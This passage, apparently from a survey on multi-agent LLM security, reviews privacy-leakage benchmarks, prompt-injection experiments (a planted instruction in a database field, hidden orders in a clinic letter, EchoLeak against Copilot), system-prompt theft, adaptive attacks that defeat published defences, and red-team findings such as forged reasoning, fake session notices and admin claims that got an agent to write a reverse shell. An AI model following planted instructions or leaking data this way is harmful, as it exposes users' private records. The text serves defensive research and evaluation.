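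Scheduling and negotiation are harder cases, because agents can't do them without revealing some information they would prefer to keep private. Two agents looking for a common free hour, for example, both have to disclose part of a calendar. Sharma and colleagues mention two benchmarks built around such tasks. In MAGPIE (Juneja and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiate over matters that depend on private information. The other, by Zou and colleagues (2026), tests calendar scheduling.

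### Agents that say too much

Sharma and colleagues studied leaks that happen without an attacker or a break-in. Two agents, each with the stored memories of a different invented person, talk to each other. One has a task to complete for its user, such as writing to a landlord, and the other plays the landlord. The ten invented people have an average of 147 personal attributes each, covering matters like health, debts and relationships. GPT-5 labelled which attributes were appropriate to share for each of 49 tasks. Pairing every person with the nine others on every task gave 4,410 conversations for each combination of models.

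The researchers measured completeness, the share of necessary attributes that the agent disclosed, and leakage, the share of inappropriate attributes that it disclosed. In six-turn conversations, Qwen3 4B Instruct reached 45.6% completeness and 4.7% leakage, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 24.5% and 0.8%. At 4.7% leakage, an agent with access to 100 attributes that are off limits for a task would disclose about five of them per conversation. Leakage rose by up to three times between one-turn and six-turn conversations.

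Sharma and colleagues conclude that capability and leakage go together in all seven of their models. But they measure capability by how much an agent discloses, so a model that discloses a lot will score high on both, however good its judgement. Qwen's completeness rate was about ten times its leakage rate, while Llama's was about thirty times its own. Llama disclosed less but was more selective, which suggests that the link is weaker than the paper claims.

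The paper also reports that models that reason step by step before answering leak more than similar models that don't. The difference was small for the 8B Qwen model (2.2% against 1.8%). For the 4B model, the paper's figures conflict. In the direct comparison, the reasoning version leaked 4.0% and Qwen3 4B Instruct 3.6%, but a few lines earlier the paper gives Instruct's leakage as 4.7%, which would reverse the order. All the models in the conversations were open-weight, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, well below the strongest systems of 2026.

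### Two permitted answers that reveal a diagnosis

In each leak described so far, a single message revealed a forbidden fact. An attacker can also infer a secret from answers that contain no forbidden facts.

Suppose an attacker knows that Ms Keller is one of 40 patients with appointments at the clinic on Thursday, and that 4 of the 40 are booked with the arrhythmia service. He puts the probability that she has a heart rhythm disorder at 4 in 40, or 10%. He asks the scheduling agent which service booking 4711 is for, and it answers "arrhythmia". This doesn't identify the patient, so the probability for Ms Keller stays at 10%. He then asks the mail agent who received the confirmation for booking 4711, and it names Ms Keller. That answer alone would also have left the probability at 10%, because it doesn't mention a service. Together, the two answers raise it to 100%. Preventing the leak requires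 knowing what the attacker has already learned from other agents.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this kind of attack in 119 scenarios. Each defending agent has its own table, which might match customer numbers to names or to purchases. An attacking agent, running on Qwen3-32B, asks one question at a time and then tries to infer the secret from the answers. It receives a correct plan in advance, so the experiment measures what a well-informed attacker could get. The scenarios also include harmless requests that require combining answers in the same way, to measure benign utility.

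The simplest defenders only reason step by step about the current question. Others also have a list of sensitive combinations and the history of earlier questions. In a more elaborate defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and wants. Two further defences use voting, where a single vote to block is enough. In one, the same agent votes several times. In the other, all agents share their question-and-answer histories and each casts a vote. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that failed, followed by the share of harmless ones that succeeded.

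| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| List of combinations and history | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Estimating the questioner's aim | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| One agent votes several times | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| All agents share histories and vote | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

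The simplest defence, shown in the first row, did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. With Qwen3-32B, 31% of each failed, and Gemini's two failure rates also match. Many of the "blocked" attacks may therefore have failed only because the attacking model made mistakes.

Patil and colleagues favour the shared vote, which has the best average of the two percentages for Gemini (79.8%). For Qwen3-32B, repeated votes by one agent did slightly better. For GPT-5, a list of forbidden combinations and a record of past questions worked as well as any more elaborate method. A clinic with a strong model could start with the list and the record, although somebody would have to think of the dangerous combinations in advance. Even in the best result, the system both stopped the harmful request completely and completed the harmless one in only 62% of the paired scenarios.

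The shared vote also has a drawback that the percentages don't measure. To judge a question about booking 4711, every agent must see the others' answers, so one record combines data that the clinic had kept apart. Yang and colleagues point out that wider monitoring can concentrate sensitive data in this way. Differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on what all answers together reveal about one person, would avoid relying on the agents' judgement.

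### Distance from the private data

An attacker inside the system can try to obtain private data by talking to other agents. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this depends on which agents may talk to each other. In groups of four to six agents, one agent held an invented private document, such as an adoption certificate. Another, the attacker, had instructions that presented gathering information as part of its job; the model often refused when the instructions openly told it to steal data. The rest cooperated normally. The group had to answer a general question that required no private data, such as why adoption certificates have a number. After at most ten rounds, the researchers counted how many of the 104 private items the attacker could reproduce or had enough information to infer.

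With Llama 3.1 70B and four agents, the attacker recovered 29.7% of the items when every agent could talk to every other and 17.5% when they were arranged in a tree. Distance from the private document had a larger effect. In a chain of six agents with the document at one end, the attacker recovered 21.8% from one step away, 13.5% from two, 6.4% from three, 3.5% from four and 1.3% from five. The share recovered fell by roughly half with each additional step, although none of the agents was trying to protect the data. Ordinary summarising and forgetting probably explain much of this decline.

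Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds, so ending conversations after five rounds would have prevented few of them. Dates and places leaked most easily, while identity and credit card numbers almost never leaked. The models seem more likely to treat a social security number as secret than the day and place of an appointment, although those details can be just as revealing if the appointment is at a clinic.

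The ranking of arrangements did not hold for every model. GPT-4o-mini leaked slightly more in a tree (6.6%) than when all four agents were connected (5.3%), but with only 104 items, that difference is little more than one item. Llama's differences were large, so they are more reliable. Changing the model affected leakage more than changing the links between agents. When all four agents were connected, GPT-4o leaked 4.7%, about a sixth of Llama's rate.

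### Stealing data that the attacker may not read

Access control, under which software checks a user's rights before releasing data, seems to offer firmer protection than an agent's discretion. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system with access control, in which an orchestrator directs a database agent and an agent that sends email. The database has a public table of employees and a private one with their social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the user has the right to see it. Otherwise, the table's existence is hidden from the agent.

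The attacker is not authorised to see the private numbers, so they plant an instruction in a text field of the public table. When an authorised manager asks which department somebody works in, the database agent reads the planted text, fetches the private numbers and instructs the orchestrator to have them emailed to an outside address. Every access check passes because the manager is entitled to the data.

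The researchers ran 3,000 attacks on each of five models, using ten attack texts in two versions each, five innocent questions and databases of three sizes. An attack counted as successful only if the right data reached the right address. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once in every 4 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked once in all its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The more successful version of each attack quoted the exact database command, but hiding the database's structure from the attacker reduced leaks only slightly.

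Even rare leaks matter when people use a system every day. Naik and colleagues calculate that a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose the data within five days in a company of 100 people, which implies that each person asks one question a day. The 3,000 failed runs with Claude Sonnet 4 don't rule out a similar outcome. If the runs had been independent, they would still be compatible with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, at which the company would expect a leak within about ten days.

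The researchers also removed the email agent and had the attacker try to copy the numbers into the public table instead. This allows a matched comparison between the database agent alone and the same agent under an orchestrator. The results table shows the number of questions per successful attack, averaged over the three database sizes.

| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
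| GPT-4.1-mini | 12–42 | 8–13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23–39 | 24–62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167–250 | 42–63 |
| o4-mini | 250 to no success | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no success | 78–500 |

The orchestrator made GPT-4.1 about three to five times as easy to attack, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had always resisted before, sometimes failed. It did not make Gemini easier to attack and may have made it harder. Naik and colleagues suspect that Claude had resisted the email version because it was trained to treat messages with strange addresses as suspicious. If so, its perfect record depended more on recognizing a familiar warning sign than on determining who may see the data.

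Mixing models confirmed that an attack's success depends heavily on which agent reads the planted text. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini below it, an attack succeeded about once in 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the instruction so that it no longer looked suspicious when it reached Claude, much as weak readers concealed forgeries from strong orchestrators in Wang and Mannby's experiment. With the roles reversed, attacks succeeded at most once in 84 questions.

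### Stealing the design of the system

The instructions that developers give their agents can be secret too, because a competitor could use them to copy the product. The self-copying attack in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* aims at these. The attacker sees only the final answer, so three things have to go right for each agent:

P(theft) = P(the query reaches the agent) × P(the agent reveals its instructions) × P(they survive to the final answer).

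If each of the three probabilities is 90%, the attacker gets the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) 73% of the time. Methods for stealing a single agent's system prompt target only the second probability. When the researchers tried four of these methods on multi-agent systems, none recovered a system prompt word for word.

Their own method, MASLeak, succeeded much more often. They tested it on 810 automatically generated systems with three to six agents. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, it recovered 72% of system prompts and 80% of task instructions verbatim. With GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 57% and 64%. The attack usually needed fewer than ten queries. The paper's headline success rate of 87% seems to be the average similarity between the stolen and original texts for GPT-4o, so the verbatim rates are easier to interpret.

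Chains leaked the most, with the attack on GPT-4o recovering about 91% of system prompts from chains and 47% from trees. A chain carries everything its agents reveal towards the final answer, while stolen text is more likely to get lost in a tree's branches. The chain was among the safest arrangements in Liu and colleagues' experiment because the attacker there held a fixed position inside the system and the data had to reach that position, whereas the attacker here reads the final output.

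This information could help an attacker get patient data, even though it contains none. If the clinic instructs its mail agent to send complete files only for emergency transfers to a hospital, an attacker who has read the instructions knows to make the next referral letter look like an emergency transfer.

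## How far benchmark scores can be trusted

Two research teams can report an attack success rate of 60% and have measured different things. One may have counted messages that carried a planted instruction, while the other counted runs in which a file reached a stranger. Yang and colleagues looked for this problem in 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen compute an attack success rate, but they differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success. Readers can rank or average these rates only if the definitions match.

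### One set of runs, five rates

Suppose testers send the clinic one malicious letter in each of 100 runs. The coordinator exchanges an order and a report with each of the other three agents, so every run has six messages. In 30 runs, the records agent includes the hidden order in its report. In 12 of those, the coordinator passes the order to the mail agent, and in 9 of those 12, the mail agent sends the patient's file to the second address.

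| What the testers count | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that carry the hidden order | (30 + 12) of 600 | 7% |
| Agents that follow it | (30 + 12 + 9) of 400 | 13% |
| Runs in which the file leaves the clinic | 9 of 100 | 9% |
| Runs in which at least one agent follows it | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Hidden orders reaching the mail agent that it obeys | 9 of 12 | 75% |

All five rates are correct, so the supplier could advertise 7% while a competitor quotes 75%. The rate per message is also easy to lower without improving security. If every agent acknowledged each message it received, the number of messages would double and the rate would fall to 3.5%.

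Patients care most about the 9% leak rate, but developers can't tell from it what to fix. The rates for each agent are more useful for this. The records agent passed on 30% of the hidden orders, the coordinator passed on 40% of those it received, and the mail agent obeyed 75% of the ones that reached it, so the mail agent is the weakest check. In another system, the records agent might stop 91% of the orders and the other two agents none. That system would also leak in 9% of runs, but it would have no protection against an attacker who bypassed the records agent, for example by writing to the shared case note.

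Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the name of the rate (per message, per agent or per run) and defining the event that counts as success. For claims about how an attack spreads, they also want a measurement at each stage.

### What the evaluations record

Researchers need more than a count of successful attacks to explain why an attack worked. Twenty of the 44 works record full traces of each run, and another 20 record the messages or actions of individual agents. The remaining four record only how an episode ended or the final output.

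Even a full trace may not show what caused a leak. The clinic's trace might show that the records agent read the letter at 9:02, that the case note contained an old approval for sending complete files, and that the file went out at 9:05. The mail agent could have acted on the letter, the approval or both. A dependency graph would help, because it links each event to the earlier events it relied on. Of the 20 works with full traces, only Agent-BOM explicitly reports such a graph. Yang and colleagues note that a graph doesn't prove causation either, and suggest replaying the run with one element changed. If the file still goes out after the testers delete the hidden line, the line wasn't necessary for the leak.

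The audit also found that 42 of the 44 works fix the system's members before the run starts. The other two let the system create some new agents, but under a single administrator. These evaluations therefore provide little evidence about how the clinic could safely admit an outside translation service halfway through a case or withdraw its access afterwards.

Some works omit details needed to repeat their tests. Only 32 give information about the models, and only 18 state exactly how many agents took part.

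### What zero successes can show

After seeing these results, the clinic's supplier improves the system, and the testers try 300 new letters. None of them works. If each letter independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

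If the true rate were higher than about 1%, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When *n* trials produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is approximately 3/*n*, as long as *n* is fairly large.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If these were independent trials, the result would still be compatible with a success rate of 2.3%.

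Trials are often not independent. The clinic's testers might have written only 60 letters and run each one five times. If a letter that fails once nearly always fails again, the 300 runs provide little more information than 60 independent runs would, and the bound rises to about 5%. The same problem arises if a language model wrote all the letters as variations on one idea.

A bigger problem is that a real attacker chooses which letter to send. The bound applies to letters from the same source as the tested ones. If one in 10,000 letters from this source gets the file out every time, testers who draw 300 at random will miss all such letters about 97% of the time. Their bound of 1% will be correct for the average letter, but an attacker who finds one of the rare ones will succeed on every attempt.

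Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses 6,000 failed injection attempts. If the attempts were independent trials, they would put the upper bound on the injection success rate at 0.05%, but Willison writes that they do not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

### How a small rate adds up

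An attacker can also try more than once. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. For the clinic's attacker, 100 attempts means mailing 100 letters and paying the postage.

This figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. At one extreme, 1 clinic in 100 might have settings that make the attack work every time, while the other 99 are immune. The average success rate would still be 1%, but sending 100 letters to one randomly chosen clinic would be no more likely to succeed than sending one. An attacker who learns from each failure and changes the next letter, however, could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

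Published results for Claude Opus 4.5, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, fall between these cases. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, reports that very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some of the tested situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so further attempts on them gained little. Testers therefore have to measure the risk from repeated attempts, because putting a single-attempt rate into the formula can't give it to them.

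### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that testers recognise every success. AgentLeak relied on software to detect leaks, and it flagged private data in the agents' messages in 68.8% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked the software on 1,000 labelled segments. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless segments and missed 7.4% of the leaks.

Let *L* be the true share of runs with a leak. If the detector made errors at the same rates on whole runs, the observed share would be

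0.688 = *L* × (1 − 0.074) + (1 − *L*) × 0.048.

Solving for *L* gives (0.688 − 0.048) / (1 − 0.074 − 0.048), or about 73%.

This is only an illustration, because the error rates apply to segments, while the 68.8% applies to runs. A run can contain several segments, and a single flagged segment makes the whole run count as leaking. With five segments and independent errors, a run without any leak would have a 22% chance of being flagged by mistake. A run with leaks in several segments would almost always be flagged. Under these assumptions, the 68.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 60%.

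Correcting the rates could therefore raise or lower them, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe them as lower bounds. False alarms were probably too rare to change the overall picture, since an expert confirmed 94 of 100 randomly sampled detected leaks. Labelling a sample of whole runs by hand would give the error rates needed for the correction.

### AgentDojo, a common test for single agents

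Another weakness of using a language model to judge an attack is that the attack may fool the judge too. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by checking the results with ordinary code. It has become a common benchmark for prompt injection against single agents. The agent works with simulated email, bank, travel and Slack accounts, and the attacker's text is in the data that its tools return. After the run, a program checks, for example, whether the agent sent an email or moved money.

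The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. Besides benign utility, Debenedetti and colleagues report two other measures. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

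The targeted attack success rate counts only attacks that achieve their whole goal. One goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the rate was 0%. A clinic would want to count a stolen file as a successful attack even if the rest of the attack failed.

The benchmark is also smaller than its 629 test cases suggest, because they reuse the same 27 goals. If an agent resisted all 629, the formula for independent trials would give an upper bound of about 0.5% on the attack success rate. But if the outcome depended only on the goal and not on the user's task, there would effectively be 27 trials, and the bound would be about 10%. The right figure is somewhere between these, depending on how much the user's task affects whether the attack succeeds.

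Small changes to the attack text had large effects. A generic message succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases, but only in about 23% when it addressed the user or the model by the wrong name. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by 10 points over the best single wording. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the testers put little effort into the attacks.

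In one of the better defences, the agent chose its tools before reading any untrusted data and could not use others later. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. This defence cannot help when the attack needs the same tools as the user's task, which was true of 17% of the test cases. The clinic's letter is such a case, because the system needs the mail tool to confirm the appointment.

The original results are from 2024 models, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) used it together with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful. AgentDyn is closer to the clinic's situation, where the system should follow the family doctor's request for an appointment within two weeks but not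 the hidden instruction in the same letter.

AgentDojo could help the clinic test its records agent. But the test includes only one agent, so it would not show whether the coordinator passes on an instruction that the records agent has summarised.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted other researchers to add attacks aimed at particular defences, but many developers of defences have relied on fixed collections of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

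All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. The team used four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text will help.
- Reinforcement learning trains another language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones.
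- Search attacks keep the most promising texts and have a language model vary them.
- In human red-teaming, people look for weaknesses themselves. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed. These are their results for three defences on AgentDojo:

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
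|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text and tells the model to ignore instructions in it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Prompt Sandwiching uses the same idea as the defence that reduced the hijacking of MetaGPT from 79% to 10% in An and colleagues' experiment. The 10% therefore measures how well the defence worked against the attacks in their benchmark, but it is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

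Filters for detecting malicious text did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The jailbreak defences RPO and Circuit Breakers failed in 98% and 100% of cases, respectively.

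The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes some of the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as caused by an injection. The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know about this check and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, so secrecy helped somewhat but did not stop most attacks.

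The increase from 1% to 95% reflects both better attack texts and more attempts. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power, and an adaptive attack reaches its success rate by searching through many attempts. In the tests of filters, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score. Whoever wrote the clinic's letter would get much less feedback, perhaps only an appointment email, but could build a copy of the system and search for a working attack there. Since the tests used different benchmarks, they also don't show which of the 12 defences is best.

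On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because a case counted as a success if any one of several hundred people succeeded. A company with valuable data may face that many attackers, but a small clinic probably won't.

### Injection results in system cards

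Developers also publish pre-release tests of their own models in documents called system cards. The following results come from a comparison on a Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
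| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The gap between the two Claude models grows from 0.3 percentage points to 3.5 over 15 attempts. The benchmark comes from an outside firm, but Anthropic published this comparison and its own models lead it, so results from an independent tester would be more convincing.

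The setting can matter even more than the model, so a score from one setting may give a buyer no reason to expect failures in another. VentureBeat reports that, according to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

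Developers differ in how much they publish about prompt injection tests. VentureBeat compared documents from four developers and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and gave rates for repeated attempts in several of these tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score, for connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark.

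None of the settings in this comparison is a multi-agent system. The reported results for Opus 5 also concern individual models and browser agents. A system card could help the clinic choose a model for its records agent, which reads the letters, but the model's score may not hold once other agents give it instructions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, resisted all of Naik and colleagues' attacks when it worked alone, but not under an orchestrator.

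## Red-team exercises and incidents in deployed systems

Suppose the clinic's supplier stored the mail program's password in the shared case note because that was the easiest way to let the agents log in. The system could pass every benchmark described so far and still be easy to break into, since no benchmark's designers could know where one supplier keeps its passwords. In a red-team exercise, testers may attack the system by any route they like, so they could find the password on the first morning. Incident reports provide further evidence because they describe harm or weaknesses in products that people already use.

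Red-team exercises and incident reports are poor evidence of how often an attack works. If a red team spends two weeks at the clinic and gets a patient's file out in three ways, those successes don't give a success rate, because the team did not draw its attempts from a fixed set and spent most of its time on whatever looked weakest. There is usually no control either, because nobody attacks the same clinic again with a single agent or without the shared case note. The supplier also decides how much to publish, and a theft that nobody noticed is never reported. A single success is still enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

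### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

The largest exercise of this kind up to 2025 was a public competition that did count attempts. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 models from eight developers. Each of the 44 simulated scenarios had an agent, its tools, the rules it had to follow and a definition of a successful attack. In one, a user got a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records. Software judged each attempt immediately, and human experts decided appeals.

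Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. They repeatedly got every model to produce every type of behaviour that the organisers had targeted.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The organisers report a rate of 12.7% because they divide successes by sessions, and a participant could try several times in one session. If both figures cover the same data, there were about 490,000 sessions with an average of three or four attempts each. The organisers also compared direct attacks, which participants typed into the chat, with indirect attacks, which they hid in data the agent read, such as a log entry.

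| Type of violation | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | no result |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often in every category that had both direct and indirect attacks, so a different mix of categories can't explain the gap. For prohibited actions, they succeeded almost nine times as often. At the clinic, the stranger who writes a letter would be more likely to succeed than the receptionist who types a dishonest request. However, the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because participants chose their own route and scenario. The more skilled ones may have preferred indirect attacks, or used them where they had already noticed a weakness.

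The prizes also affected the results, because they rewarded the number of successes and the speed of finding them, which encouraged participants to reuse whatever worked. One template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested with Llama 3.3 70B. The 62,000 successes therefore represent far fewer separate weaknesses. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which the organisers think may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because participants had already practised on other models for weeks.

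Common methods included text that imitates the developer's instructions, a false notice that a new session has begun under different rules, and a forged train of thought in which the model seems to have already considered and approved the request. Like the forged error messages in Triedman and colleagues' experiments, these methods give the model false information about its situation, so the attacker doesn't have to argue against its rules.

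The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attempts, most models broke them for nearly all behaviours. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a library of proven attacks. The results for the two new models show that the attacker can develop those attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were the most likely to work elsewhere.

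All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 did much better on the later Gray Swan benchmark. More importantly for the clinic, the competition mainly tested single agents. Participants attacked a tool-using assistant through its chat or its data, and the organisers reported results by model, violation and route of attack. Like AgentDojo's results, these are relevant to the clinic's records agent but not to what the other agents would do with its report.

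### Four failures that kept recurring

Professional red teams work more slowly and on real installations. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by the company's own red team, reported in 2026, on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run around the clock. The same four failures kept recurring, whatever software the agents were built on:

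- *No restriction on who may use the agent.* Several agents held an individual employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network.
- *Tools that can run arbitrary code.* Permission to run a project's tests or install a package looks harmless, but it lets the agent run any program that an attacker has put in the tests or the package. An agent that can only write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later executes.
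- *No limit on outgoing network connections.* An attacker can use these to send data out or to take direct control of the agent's computer.
- *Passwords and access tokens in plain text.* The team found them in configuration files, command histories and code repositories that the agent could read.

Each failure makes the others worse. Suppose the clinic's records agent answers anyone on the network and runs with the office manager's login. A temporary employee asks it to run a small program, which collects the manager's access token and sends it outside the clinic over an open network connection. The attacker can then use the manager's access without the agent, so improving the agent's judgement would no longer help.

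NVIDIA's account also describes how much work each defence makes for the attacker, which a success rate would leave out. Where the network blocked unapproved connections, the red team had to do everything through conversation with the agent. It had to get around output filters and restart sessions when the agent began to refuse, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. It still obtained some passwords by leading the agent towards them in small steps until the agent printed them in its reply. Blocking connections doesn't stop passwords leaking through the chat, so the better remedy is to keep them where the agent can't read them.

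The most common defence the team met was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to check its inputs or outputs. Claiming to be an administrator or to be debugging the system often defeated this defence, and one agent wrote and ran a reverse shell on request. NVIDIA therefore recommends limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model's control. The company makes one of the sandboxes (closed environments for running programs) that the article's summary suggests, but the advice doesn't depend on that product.

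The article describes what the team typically saw "when an agent proved exploitable". The four failures would look the same whether ten of twelve agents had been exploited or ten of two hundred, so they are a good checklist for the clinic but a poor basis for estimating its risk. In a system with several agents, the checklist's access restrictions also have to cover requests from other agents as well as people. The mail agent, for example, should accept orders from the coordinator and refuse them from the rented scheduling agent.

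### Eighty agents over sixteen days

Most tests end soon after the attack, but Techno-Science reports on a 2026 trial that ran for 16 days. Researchers built eight small virtual worlds with ten agents in each. The agents ran on several models and could use tools, talk to each other and store memories. The researchers tried to deceive them by hiding malicious instructions in content, introducing false information, and exposing agents' private memories to others.

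None of the eight worlds resisted all three attacks, but that is a demanding standard, and the result is compatible with attacks that fail half the time. If each world had an independent 50% chance of resisting each attack, it would resist all three only one time in eight, and the chance that all eight worlds would fail to resist at least one attack would be (7/8)^8, or about 34%. The researchers also designed the environment to expose the weaknesses of multi-agent systems, so the eight worlds aren't a sample of what companies use.

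Some agents recognised that content was dangerous and warned their neighbours, but then interacted with it anyway. A tester who counted warnings as successful resistance would have scored these agents too highly. In every world that received the false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it, and others could then receive it as if it were true.

Some agents also saved malicious instructions to memory. In one case, agents stored a malicious web address, and one of them visited it about 46 hours later. A test that ended the day after the attack would have recorded it as a failed attack.

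The clinic can see from a simple calculation how much the length of a test matters. Suppose that 20 out of 100 malicious letters leave an instruction in a case note, and that each day there is a 10% chance that an agent reads a given instruction for the first time and follows it. The expected number of successful letters after *d* days is

20 × (1 − 0.9^*d*).

This gives 2 after one day, about 10 after a week and about 19 after a month. The supplier could honestly report an attack success rate of 2%, 10% or 19% for the same system and the same letters. Anyone reporting a rate for a system with memory should therefore state how long the testers watched after each attack. The total length of the trial is not enough, because testers could not have observed a 46-hour delay after an attack on the last of 16 days.

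Testers can find stored instructions without waiting for them to take effect. After each attack, they can search the agents' memories for the planted text and count every copy as a possible later failure. They can also trigger early the event that would make an agent read the memory. At the clinic, a line in a case note may do nothing until the patient's next appointment in six months, so simulating that appointment would be a better test than running the system for two days. Hours are a poor measure of exposure when some agents do hundreds of tasks in the same period and others do none.

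### Data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot

In February 2024, well before these exercises, a researcher discovered a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial assistant that can search a company's email and documents. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the attack. An attacker sends an email with planted instructions, which make Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and hide what it finds in a link as invisible characters. The data leaves the company only if the user clicks the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July.

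EchoLeak, a flaw in the same product from 2025, did not need the click. The security company Aim Security discovered it, and the full title of *EchoLeak* (2025) presents it as the first real exploit of its kind against a production system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how four ordinary features combined to make it possible:

1. Anyone could send the victim an email.
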